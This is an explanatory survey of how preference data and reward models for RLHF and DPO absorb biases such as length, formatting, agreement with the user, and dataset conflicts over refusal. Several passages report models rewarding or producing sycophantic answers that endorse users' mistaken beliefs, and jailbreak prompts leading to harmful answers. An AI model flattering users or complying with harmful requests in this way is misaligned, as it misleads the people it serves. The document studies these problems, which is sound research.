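The ties barely hurt performance on familiar data, and the kind of tie affected the results even when the amount of data was the same. In the neural network experiment, making ties 25% of the data raised accuracy under reversed correlations from about 25% to about 70%. Both experiments used artificial data in which the researchers knew the true value of every option, so they don't show how well ties would work against length bias or sycophancy in ordinary preference data.

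*Tie Training Can Make DPO/RLHF-Trained AIs Generalize Better*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that ties have an advantage over more targeted data. For example, developers could counter a bias towards length with pairs in which the better answer is also shorter. This works only for behaviours that they can name and measure, and too many such pairs would make the model averse to length. Ties with random labels stop changing a feature's weight once it reaches zero, and they act on any spurious feature that differs between the tied answers. Companies could also collect ties cheaply by letting labellers declare two answers equally good. The researchers believe that some companies already do this but discard the tied pairs.

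The main difficulty is deciding which answers are equally good. Suppose a hasty judge prefers answers that merely look good, and a careful judge is misled less often. If the careful judge picks the ties, training on them can reduce the weight on features that mislead only the hasty judge. The researchers concede in the discussion below the post that this can't correct errors the careful judge also makes. If the careful judge wrongly rates a flattering answer as equal to an honest one, the pair would enter the data as a tie, although the honest answer should have won.

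Ties also differ in how much they help, and a tie has no effect if the model already scores both answers equally. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) therefore train a model on ordinary pairs first, then use it to choose ties from a pool. One selection rule estimates how much each tie would reduce reliance on spurious features, which requires computationally intensive gradient calculations. A second rule needs less computation and picks the ties with the largest score gaps, since any gap between two equally good answers is a mistake. The researchers prove that the second rule is the best one that uses only score gaps, provided that the spurious differences follow a particular normal distribution.

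They tested the rules on a version of the hotel task and an emoji task. In the emoji task, the safer of two answers was always preferred, and it usually contained more emojis in training but fewer in the test. With 500 ties chosen by score gap, accuracy under reversed correlations was 92.1% on hotels and 68.4% on emojis, compared with 74.6% and 59.3% for 500 randomly chosen ties. Choosing ties by score gap therefore reduces the data needed, but the method requires an existing pool of reliable ties. The researchers made theirs by altering details they knew to be irrelevant.

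### What reward models memorise

A linear model can fit a surprising label only by changing a weight that applies to every answer, but a neural reward model can also memorise the particular pair. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured how much memorisation happens and for which pairs.

They trained reward models on 25 random subsets of the same data, with each pair in 20 subsets and missing from 5. For each pair, they compared the average probability that the models trained on it gave to the human's choice with the average from the models that weren't. If the probability is 95% with the pair in the training data and 40% without it, the models have memorised the pair, but if it is 95% in both cases, they have learned something general that covers it.

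The data came from two collections in which people chatted with language models and judged the answers. PRISM supplied about 57,900 pairs, with answers from 21 models. Community supplied about 137,000 pairs, and the competing answers to each message came from the same model. The researchers described each answer with 84 features, including length, emotion, politeness, refusal and sycophancy. They trained a small network to predict the models' performance on each pair from the differences in these features, together with information about the users and conversations.

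The reward models had only about 1 billion parameters, although a reduced version of the experiment with a larger model led to the same conclusions. Each estimate for unseen pairs is based on only five models. Verhoeven and colleagues stress that their results are associations and don't establish which features caused the memorisation.

One of the strongest predictors of memorisation was the margin, meaning how much better people rated the chosen answer than the rejected one. The reward models did much better on high-margin pairs they had trained on, but hardly any better on high-margin pairs they had not seen. This is surprising because the factor 1 − p reduces the influence of easy pairs as the model becomes more confident. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that widening the score gap on pairs the model already gets right is a safe way to reduce the total loss. They would prefer the model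 to apply general rules to the obvious cases and use memory for the subtle ones instead.

Part of the effect in PRISM may arise because the loss included the user's margin. In Community, the loss did not include the margin, and the researchers had to estimate it from other users' annotations. The estimated margin still predicted memorisation strongly, so the loss is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

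In PRISM, the strongest predictor was which language model had written each answer. The reward models were not given the language models' names, but each language model has a recognisable style. The reward models gave higher scores to answers from the language models that people tended to prefer, then memorised many of the pairs in which people had chosen an answer from a usually less popular one. This resembles the mean difference in the theorem above. If chosen answers come disproportionately from one language model, the reward model gives more weight to that language model's habits, including habits that had nothing to do with people's choices.

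The Community results showed a different effect of how the data were collected. Reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from users with no education beyond secondary school. These users did not differ from the others in English proficiency or in the topics they discussed, but nearly all of them came from a second round of recruitment. The models seem to have memorised something specific to that round that would help little with other users.

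The reward models relied on length more for unseen pairs than for pairs from their training data. They had learned a general rule that longer and more complex answers are better, and had memorised the exceptions. In PRISM, the pairs the models had memorised most were often ones where the person had chosen a very brief answer, sometimes a single word. When a new question calls for a one-word answer, a memorised exception is unlikely to help, so the model falls back on the general rule.

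Compliance followed the same pattern. The reward models readily learned that answers that do what the user asked tend to win, but they did substantially worse on pairs in which the person had preferred a refusal. In PRISM, they also had to memorise cases in which the chosen answer contained a disclaimer. Behaviour B in the invented example could get a high weight from 50 pairs because it was a separate, clearly visible feature. Justified refusals are harder to learn, because the model has to recognise what makes a refusal right in one conversation and wrong in another. If it doesn't, the pairs in which a refusal won conflict with a much larger number in which the compliant answer won.

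Sycophancy contributed little to the reward models' performance overall, but the models did markedly worse on unseen pairs where only the chosen answer accepted the user's framing without question. So in these two datasets, the models had not learned a general rule that people prefer answers that adopt their framing, even though some people chose such answers.

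## What labellers reward, and how their disagreements are merged

The weight a reward model learns to give a behaviour depends largely on how often labellers prefer answers with that behaviour. Psychologists describe such judgements with the lens model, in which people infer a quality they cannot observe directly, such as accuracy, from visible cues such as length, tone and layout. An answer with these cues can therefore win comparisons even when it lacks the quality they suggest.

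### What people say they want and what they reward

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared people's stated priorities with their ratings in PRISM, one of the two datasets Verhoeven and colleagues used to study memorisation. The analysis covers 1,396 participants and 29,347 rated answers. Participants first rated how important seven qualities of an AI's answers were to them. In each conversation, up to four of 21 language models answered the participant's opening message, and the participant rated each answer from 1 to 100.

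The researchers measured twelve features of each answer's text. Seven were rough proxies for the qualities covered in the survey. For example, they used the density of numbers and names as a proxy for factuality. The other five, including length, were features the survey did not cover. The researchers then used a regression to compare answers to the same message, controlling for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared on the screen. The table shows the change in rating points associated with an increase of one standard deviation in each feature.

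| Feature | Rating points | In the survey? |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 | No |
| Relevance to the message | +3.69 | Yes, for helpfulness |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 | No |
| Coherence | +1.58 | Yes |
| Cautionary phrases | +0.05 | Yes, for safety |
| Refusal or disclaimer language | −2.14 | No |

Length had the largest weight of all twelve features. It still counted for 1.84 points in later turns, where participants compared two answers from the same model. The weight was higher for long messages and controversial topics.

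In the survey, participants rated the importance of helpfulness at 89.6 out of 100 on average, factuality at 88.7 and safety at 80.5. On average, these priorities had no detectable effect on how they rated answers. If they had, people who cared more about factuality than about other qualities, for example, would have given extra points to answers dense with facts. Averaged over the seven qualities, giving a quality higher priority raised its weight in a person's ratings by only 0.09 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

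The stand-ins were poor measures of what participants perceived, so this result doesn't show that people misreport what they value. The density of numbers and names hardly predicted whether a participant found an answer factual, but length did. Chen and colleagues therefore replaced the text features with other participants' opinions of the model that had written the answer. With this measure, a higher priority raised the matching weight by 0.93 points. The effect disappeared when the researchers deliberately matched priorities with the wrong qualities. People seem to reward the qualities they say they value, as they perceive them, but they tend to perceive longer answers as more factual.

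The perception may often be right, because the median answer had only 57 words and a longer one may well have contained more useful information. The researchers had no independent check of accuracy. A later section covers the controlled tests needed to separate length from content.

Participants' written comments revealed more about how much weight they gave length than their priorities did. A simple program found requests for longer or more detailed answers from 24% of participants and requests for shorter ones from 7%, though it missed most indirect requests. People who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight. The estimated difference between someone who never made a request about length and someone who asked for brevity in all their other conversations was 6.16 points, more than the average weight given to length. The pattern was weaker but still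 held when the researchers counted only requests from earlier conversations. After accounting for these requests, the researchers found that participants' relative priorities added no detectable information about the weight they gave length.

Participants also differed in how much they valued length. On a standardised scale, its average weight was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between participants. If individual weights follow a normal distribution, about 9% of participants prefer shorter answers, other things being equal. A single reward model applies the same length weight to everyone. Personalising the model is difficult because the median participant had only six conversations. The most useful personal information improved predictions of people's choices by 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of the average participant improved them by 1.11 points.

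### Errors that sound confident

PRISM could not show whether visible cues mislead people about accuracy. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* by instructing language models to answer either authoritatively or with caution and uncertainty. Crowdworkers marked the errors in each answer without seeing the instructions, and the researchers then checked a subset themselves.

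Crowdworkers marked factual errors in 2.2% of the assertive answers, while the researchers found them in 24.6%. For the cautious answers, the figures were 7.1% and 12.5%. The crowdworkers therefore judged the assertive answers more accurate than the cautious ones, when they were less accurate. The cautious answers contained fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. Each of the researchers' figures is based on only about 60 answers, but their error rate for the assertive answers is far higher than the crowdworkers'.

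The crowdworkers were told to check facts with Google or Wikipedia. But they received £0.60 per pair and typically earned over £13 an hour, which implies they spent less than three minutes on each pair, reading two answers and checking both for seven kinds of error. Refusals take no research to spot. In a related experiment, they lowered overall quality ratings more than any other error, and much more than factual errors did.

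When people were instructed to look for specific errors before rating an answer, those errors were also more strongly related to their overall ratings. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* suggests using trained and well-paid labellers as a partial remedy. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports similar problems in a different setting. Evaluators treated dense answers with many references as better, whether or not the references were credible, and sometimes missed factual errors in them.

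### Agreement with the user

Agreement is another cue that is easy to notice, especially for the person whose opinion is at stake. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, estimated its weight from 15,000 pairs of answers in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these comparisons predicted the human label correctly for 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data.

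No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rise from 50% to 56% corresponds to a score gap of 0.24. Matching the user's views and being truthful both raised an answer's chance of winning. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one.

The researchers then compared truthful answers with sycophantic ones, which endorsed the user's mistaken belief, on 266 common misconceptions. The preference model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored a persuasive sycophantic answer higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction with an explanation to the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it chose the sycophantic answer 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.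 They did not hold the mistaken beliefs and could not look anything up, so their errors came from being persuaded, not from wanting to be agreed with.

Although agreeing with a user who is right is correct, people often cited this work as evidence that human feedback teaches models to flatter. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones. They used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. For three datasets, they calculated the share of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user, minus the share in which it agreed less. HH-RLHF contains choices by crowdworkers, Chatbot Arena contains votes by users of its website, and Community Alignment contains judgements from people in five countries.

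| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested, factual | +9.8% | +7.8% | +1.1% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

In all three datasets, the two answers most often agreed with the user equally. In HH-RLHF, which Sharma and colleagues had analysed, the preference for agreement was much stronger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones. The pattern is reversed in Chatbot Arena, where the voter is the person who made the claim. So how much a dataset rewards sycophancy depends on who is judging and what users have said.

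These gaps are raw associations, so they may partly reflect other differences, such as length or politeness. The earlier regression controlled for 22 other features but gave agreement the same weight whether the user was right or wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even appropriate agreement can cause problems. If users in the training data are mostly right, agreement predicts the label for good reason, but a reward model that cannot distinguish correct users from mistaken ones will also reward agreement with the mistaken ones.

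### Labellers who are inconsistent or under strain

The same person can also judge similar answers differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looks for cases where one labeller's scores for similar prompts and answers differ by at least 15 points. Such cases were routine for the typical labeller, not just for a few unreliable ones. Random variation of this kind makes preferences look weaker and brings weights closer to zero, but variation in a common direction can create a weight.

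Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that strain could affect many labellers in the same way. Labellers who have spent weeks reading distressing material might start to favour answers that offer immediate emotional reassurance. Suppose rested labellers are evenly split between a reassuring answer and a more measured one, strained labellers choose the reassuring one 70% of the time, and a quarter of the labels come from strained labellers. The reassuring answer then wins 55% of comparisons, and reassurance gets a fitted weight of ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.20. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not reduce that weight. Checking agreement between labellers might not reveal the problem either, because people under the same strain could make the same mistake.

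This proposal sets out five testable predictions, an audit protocol and a plan for a pilot study, but reports no new data. Most public evidence of strain concerns people who moderate harmful content, and it is unclear how often they also compare chatbot answers. Public preference datasets rarely record workload, breaks or what a labeller read beforehand, so outside researchers would find the idea hard to test.

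### How fitting merges a divided group

Even careful, consistent labellers can disagree because they want different things. An ordinary reward model has no information about who chose between the answers. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the label but is missing from the model's input, including the labeller's identity, mood and instructions.

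Bradley–Terry fitting merges hidden differences between labellers by Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other answers, over all labellers. Fitting provably ranks the answers exactly by their Borda counts when data are unlimited, comparisons are spread evenly over the answers, and the model is free to give each answer any score.

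This follows from the balance of pushes described in the previous section. At the best fit, each answer's average predicted chance of winning equals its actual average win rate. The predicted chance rises with the answer's score, so the answer with the highest win rate must have the highest score.

Suppose a user asks whether to quit a job. Answer A gives blunt advice, B weighs the options and C is vague. Sixty percent of labellers rank them A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its Borda count is 60%. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so its count is 70%. C's is 20%. The fitted scores put B about 0.3 above A, even though 60% of labellers prefer A to B.

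Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda count favours answers that many people find acceptable over answers that divide them, and that critics think this rewards blandness. The result also depends on which answers are compared. Without C, A would win, and adding more versions of C would increase B's lead. This matters because language models readily produce many near-copies of an answer. Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting, which replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule. That rule ranks answers by how many majority contests they win and would put A first.

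None of these rules considers how much people gain or lose. Suppose that a behaviour makes 60% of people better off by 1 unit and 40% worse off by 5, and that each labeller always picks the answer that is better for them. In pairs that differ only in this behaviour, answers with it win 60% of the time, so

fitted weight = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ +0.41

mean benefit = 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4

The reward model favours a behaviour that does more harm than good on average. The weight would still be +0.41 if the minority lost 500 units each, because each of them can only report that the other answer is better, not how much better.

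Siththaranjan and colleagues give a more realistic example. An assistant for college applicants learns from the preferences of its customers, who mostly come from well-off families. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are aid for low-income students, so training makes the assistant mention the grants less. The majority has slightly less to read, while some low-income students miss information that could determine whether they can afford college.

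Noisy choices can preserve some information about the size of gains and losses. If each person in the numerical example follows the Bradley–Terry model, those who gain 1 unit choose the behaviour 73% of the time, and those who lose 5 choose it less than 1% of the time. The behaviour then wins 44% of comparisons, and its weight is −0.24. The sign is now correct because people with more at stake choose more consistently. But the effect soon levels off, and raising the loss from 5 units to 50 changes the weight only to −0.25.

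Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that if people's disagreements vary in the same way for every answer, fitting usually avoids this problem and ranks the answers by their mean benefit. But they prove that no deterministic method can always recover this ranking from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Labellers who understand the rule may also have a reason to misreport their preferences to influence the result.

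### Predicting a range of scores

Their proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. One version predicts a mean μ and a spread σ. The probability that answer A beats answer B is then

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which plays the role of the logistic function in the Bradley–Terry model. A second version divides the scale into steps and predicts a probability for each one. In both, a wide range indicates that hidden context strongly affects how people judge the answer.

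The researchers tested the method on the helpfulness and harmlessness labels in HH-RLHF. They did not tell the models which objective each label reflected, and measured how much of the variation in scores the answers explained. For the first version of the method, this share was 89% with only the helpfulness data, 77% with only the harmlessness data and 53% with both combined. The drop showed that the combined data contained a hidden conflict.

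They also used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. Ranking answers by the mean of the second version's predicted range raised this to 32%, while ranking them by the first percentile, a pessimistic estimate that the score exceeds 99% of the time, lowered it to 13%. The new method judged helpfulness with 66% accuracy, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

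Pessimistic scoring would also reject the behaviour that benefits 60% of people by 1 unit and harms the other 40% by 5 units. But scoring by the first percentile gives small minorities great influence, so it could reject a behaviour that helps 98% of people and slightly annoys the rest.

The model must also learn the spread from the same comparisons. A 60% win rate fits a difference in means of 0.25 with a combined spread of 1, or a difference of 2.5 with a combined spread of 10. Comparisons with other answers can help distinguish these cases. If an answer splits people 60–40 against each of two others, and everyone considers one of those two much better than the other, the first answer's own spread must be large. These comparisons still don't show how many units of benefit that spread represents.

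### Recording how strongly people prefer an answer

Developers can ask labellers how much better the preferred answer is. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) collected such labels for NVIDIA in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Three to five labellers compared each pair and rated the preferred answer as slightly better, better or much better, recorded as 1, 2 or 3. They could not declare a tie but could reject both answers as invalid.

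With m as the recorded strength and d as the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, the researchers compared three losses:

- Ordinary: −log σ(d)
- Margin: −log σ(d − m), which asks for a larger score gap when the preference is stronger
- Scaled: −m × log σ(d), which counts a preference of strength 3 as three ordinary labels

On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better of two answers, the ordinary and margin versions both scored 91.5 and the scaled version scored 92.7. So the strength labels helped only with the scaled loss.

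RewardBench has one designated correct answer per pair, so it doesn't show how strength labels deal with real disagreement. The data preparation also removed most of the disagreement. Weighted agreement among the raw labels was 0.489 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which the researchers call moderate. For each pair, they averaged the three most similar judgements, and they excluded pairs where those judgements were more than two points apart or the average rounded to zero. This raised agreement to 0.878.

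Applied to the behaviour that splits people 60–40, this filter has a large effect. Suppose three people judge each pair, those who gain 1 unit call their choice "slightly better", and those who lose 5 call theirs "much better". Any mixed group has judgements of +1 and −3, four points apart, so the filter removes the pair. Only unanimous groups remain. They make up 28% of the pairs, and the behaviour wins 77% of those. The fitted weights are:

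| Loss | All individual labels | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +0.41 | +1.22 |
| Margin | +0.40 | +1.88 |
| Scaled | −0.69 | +0.12 |

Only the scaled loss with all labels kept gives the behaviour a negative weight, in line with its mean benefit of −1.4. Under that loss, 40 strong objections count for 120 and 60 mild preferences count for 60. The margin loss hardly changes the result because each pair's effect on a weight is capped, however large the margin. Filtering for agreement makes even the scaled weight positive, because all three labellers in a group are less likely to come from the minority than from the majority. The filter can therefore magnify the majority's preference while making the data look more reliable.

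Strength labels also require people to use the scale the same way. One person's "much better" may be another's "slightly better", and a loss of 5 and a loss of 500 get the same rating if both are at the top of the scale. Labellers can only report how strongly they feel when they read an answer, so the label leaves out harm that appears later.

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* that a single binary label has the same weight whether 55% or 95% of people would agree with it. Estimating that share to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, can take 97 labels per pair, which is too expensive for a large dataset.

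They instead trained a first reward model on the binary labels and used its score gaps to estimate how one-sided each pair was. They then trained a new reward model on only the pairs with the largest gaps. GPT-4 compared the resulting chat models' answers with the human-preferred answers in HH-RLHF. For a policy based on Llama 2, the win rate rose from 80% with all the data to 90% with the 60% of pairs that had the largest gaps. Mistral improved from 64% to 75% with half the data, and a smaller model from 65% to 70% with 40%. These are each model's best results among the proportions they tried. Keeping too little data lowered performance, which they attribute to the reward model learning an oversimplified preference.

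This method improves average results without recording strength of preference. A pair can have a small gap because its answers are almost equally good, because the labels are noisy, or because people disagree strongly. When GPT-4 judged pairs repeatedly in a test, its verdicts were less consistent on pairs with small gaps, but that inconsistency doesn't show which cause is responsible. The filter would treat the behaviour that leaves a minority 5 units worse off the same as one that leaves them half a unit worse off, because both produce a gap of 0.41. It would also discard the near-equal pairs that Moya and colleagues use to reduce spurious weights.

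## Which behaviours a preference dataset can measure

Labellers can choose only between the answers they are shown. Their preference for brevity, caution or a religious tone will appear in the labels only if some pairs contain one answer with that quality and one without. The choice of pairs therefore limits what a reward model can learn, however careful the labellers are.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, describe a preference dataset as the result of three draws:

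P(prompt) × P(answers A and B | prompt) × P(label | prompt, A and B)

Usually a person writes the prompt, one or more language models write the answers, and a labeller picks the answer they prefer. Errors can enter at each step. The prompts may come from people with unusual tastes, such as medical experts who prefer jargon, or may leave out the situations in which a behaviour matters. The answers may also be too similar to show which behaviour the labeller prefers.

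The labels depend on who supplies them. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), a language model relabelled 155,577 pairs from Arena and agreed with the human label 68% of the time. Human labellers often disagree with one another too, so the model was not necessarily a worse judge than a second person would have been.

### When the answers never differ

If the two answers in every pair match on a behaviour, the reward model's weight for that behaviour has to come from another source, such as the underlying language model or related behaviours that do vary within pairs.

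Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, show that a model's earlier training, as well as the preference data, can affect how much refusal survives preference training. They continued the initial training of two copies of a language model with 1 billion parameters, one on ordinary web text and the other on text about handling harmful requests. After identical fine-tuning, both refused harmful requests about equally often. The researchers then applied DPO to both with the same 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. The refusal rate fell by 32 percentage points in the first copy and 24 in the second.

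Candidate answers can be uniform. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries about answers to everyday prompts and compared their choices with the output of 21 language models. They used two standard dimensions from research on values, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from survival (an emphasis on security) to self-expression.

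People's preferences were spread widely over both dimensions, but the models' English answers were almost all secular and self-expressive. They matched only 41% of people's preference scores. When a model wrote four answers to a prompt, on average only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer, and 30% included one that emphasised survival. Having the models choose words more randomly did not reliably widen the range of values.

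Zhang and colleagues then tested whether training could teach a model one of these values. A language model judge labelled pairs of answers to prompts from PRISM, always choosing the answer that better fitted the target value. With PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, the fine-tuned models beat their original versions only about as often as expected by chance. The researchers then asked a single model to write four answers at once to "represent diverse values". With these answers, the win rates rose to about 70–90%. The same judge labelled the pairs and evaluated the results in both cases, so the improvement came from the change in answers. These experiments trained policies, not separate reward models, but one of the training methods was DPO, which uses an implicit reward.

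### Finding the differences automatically

The audits described so far start with a list of behaviours and can miss any that are not on it. Movva and colleagues instead extract the list from the dataset's answer pairs. They call the features that vary between the two answers the dataset's measurable preferences, because labels could reveal a preference about them. They call the features that predict the labels its expressed preferences.

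Their method first converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds its input from a few active features, then learns to reconstruct these differences. It has 32 features for each dataset, and about four are active for a typical pair. A feature's sign shows which answer has more of it.

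In the second step, a language model reads five pairs with high values of a feature and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". Another language model checks the description by marking which answer fits it better in 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if these marks correlate significantly with the feature's values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features pass.

Only the third step uses the labels. For each feature, a logistic regression estimates

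P(A preferred) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

where z is the feature's value for the pair, ℓ is the difference in word count, α is a constant, and β and γ are fitted coefficients. The researchers convert β into an average change in win rate, holding the difference in length constant.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets: Arena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, a set of Reddit comments with upvotes as labels, the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, and the mixture used to train the open model Tulu 3. To test whether the features captured what mattered to labellers, they also trained an ordinary reward model on each of the first five. On average, the features achieved 67% of that model's improvement over chance in predicting labels. The share was 93% on Arena but only 30% on HH-RLHF, so the features omit much of what predicts the HH-RLHF labels.

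The missing information probably includes accuracy. The researchers removed mathematics, coding and other questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is right. The method also leaves out the prompt. Including the prompt hardly improved predictions on most datasets, but it helped on HH-RLHF, where the same behaviour may be right for one request and wrong for another.

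The descriptions are approximate, and the effects are associations adjusted for length but not for the other features. A reward model may learn such an association even if the behaviour itself did not influence the labellers.

### Effect and prevalence

The table gives the change in win rate, in percentage points, and the prevalence for some of the features that Movva and colleagues found.

| Dataset | Behaviour | Change in win rate | Prevalence |
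|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text (Markdown) | +19 | 45% |
| Arena | Answers without asking for clarification | −3 | 25% |
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of lists | −48 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises eco-friendly options | −34 | 13% |
| Community Alignment | Says the answer depends on the person | +1 | 12% |
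| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 9% |
| PRISM | Asks a follow-up question | −5 | 27% |
| PRISM | Answers only "yes" | −32 | 3% |

Prevalence is a poor guide to effect size. In Arena, formatting differs in nearly three times as many pairs as refusal but has a smaller effect. The two HH-RLHF behaviours have the same effect, although one is more than twice as prevalent. Across all features, the correlation between prevalence and effect size is about 0.5 in Community Alignment, 0.4 in Arena and Reddit, close to zero in PRISM, and slightly negative in HH-RLHF. These correlations are imprecise because each dataset has only 22 to 31 features.

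Even a strong correlation would not prove that frequency raises a weight. The change in win rate describes what labellers chose when the answers differed in a behaviour, and it doesn't depend on how many such pairs there were. In a linear model fitted to the Arena pairs, the first update to each weight would be roughly proportional to prevalence times effect, which is 45 × 19 = 855 for formatting and 16 × 31 = 496 for refusal. The formatting weight would at first grow about 1.7 times as fast as the refusal weight, but the refusal weight would end up negative and larger in magnitude.

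An average effect can also hide disagreement among labellers. Prose has the most negative average effect in Community Alignment, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of its labellers prefer prose to lists. No other feature they measured divided labellers as much.

### How the source of the answers changes what varies

PRISM and Community Alignment both asked participants to start conversations about values. PRISM drew the answers independently from many models, while Community Alignment asked a single model for answers with diverse values, the technique that worked in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues.

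As a result, the two datasets measure different preferences. In PRISM, answers about abortion or religion often differ in whether they engage with the question, as well as in tone and style, so PRISM provides more evidence about refusal than Community Alignment does. Answers in Community Alignment are more consistent in style and vary in content, for example between luxury and budget travel or between optimism and criticism, so they provide more evidence about which values and suggestions people favour. Using one model also removes stylistic differences between models, which Verhoeven and colleagues found to be the strongest predictor of memorisation in PRISM.

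Asking for diversity can create a new problem if the added content doesn't suit the prompt. Eco-friendly emphasis has a large negative effect in Community Alignment, and the examples suggest that labellers rejected it because it didn't fit the request. One user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the rejected answer recommended renting or buying second-hand. Another asked how to build a website, and the rejected answer began with the site's environmental impact. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the labellers describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

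These labellers probably objected to irrelevant advice, not to sustainability. But if the dataset contains few prompts for which environmental advice is useful, a reward model could learn to penalise it everywhere. A model can learn the wrong general rule even when every pair is labelled correctly, if the dataset lacks the prompts and answers that would contradict that rule.

### Mixing datasets that disagree

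Developers often combine several preference datasets, but the labels may favour a behaviour in one dataset and disfavour it in another. To compare datasets, Movva and colleagues had a language model mark the same behaviours in up to 10,000 pairs from each. Direct, specific answers were popular in every dataset, but flippant jokes raised the win rate on Reddit and Arena and lowered it on HH-RLHF.

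The datasets conflict more seriously over refusal. In HH-RLHF, engaging with a violent or illegal request lowers an answer's win rate by 14 points. In PKU-SafeRLHF, fulfilling a harmful request lowers it by 34 points. In Arena, refusing lowers it by 31 points. The strongest examples in Arena are proper refusals of toxic requests that lost to answers that complied. Arena voters also preferred more sexually explicit answers, even after the researchers removed every pair that contained an explicit refusal.

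When developers combine such datasets, the number of pairs in each helps determine which group's preference prevails. Suppose refusal wins 70% of 1,000 pairs in one dataset and 30% of 3,000 pairs in another. Fitted separately, the datasets would give refusal weights of +0.85 and −0.85. In the combined data, refusal wins 1,600 of 4,000 pairs, so its weight is ln(0.4/0.6) ≈ −0.41. Adding 3,000 more pairs like those in the second dataset lowers the weight to −0.59. A developer who adds a large dataset to improve style may therefore also change the weight on refusal.

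A neural reward model can avoid some of this averaging if the prompts indicate which rule applies, but not if the same kind of request has opposite labels. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) examined such conflicts in DPO training with two small language models, GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B. The implicit reward increasingly favoured the majority's choices, while its margins on the minority's choices became more negative.

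*Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) found that DPO on all of a pooled dataset performed much worse as conflicts in the data increased. Using ratings of separate qualities to select the training pairs kept performance stable. Someone must still decide how to combine the qualities, and the selection may discard disagreements that reflect real differences between people.

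### Reversing the labels on refusal

If an unwanted preference comes from identifiable pairs, developers can change those pairs and keep the rest of the dataset. Movva and colleagues tested this on Arena. They swapped the chosen and rejected answers in up to 1,000 of the pairs with the strongest values of the refusal feature. They then trained reward models, based on a 3-billion-parameter language model, on the original and changed datasets.

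They measured the result on the safety section of *RewardBench 2*, a public test by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025). Each item contains one answer that rightly declines to comply and three that comply. The reward model passes an item if it gives the first answer the highest score, so random guessing would pass 25% of the time. The model trained on the original labels passed 8.9% of the time, below chance, because it had learned to score compliance higher. The model trained with 1,000 labels reversed passed 46.2% of the time. Performance on the other sections, including mathematics and instruction-following, did not change significantly.

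The experiment is stronger evidence than the regression, because the researchers changed the labels and observed a change in the reward model. It also shows that a small set of pairs can have a large effect on one behaviour. But 46.2% is still low, since several of the leading reward models in Malik and colleagues' original results scored above 95%. Because the right answer in every safety item is to decline, a reward model that favoured all refusals would also score well. None of the other sections specifically tests for needless refusals.

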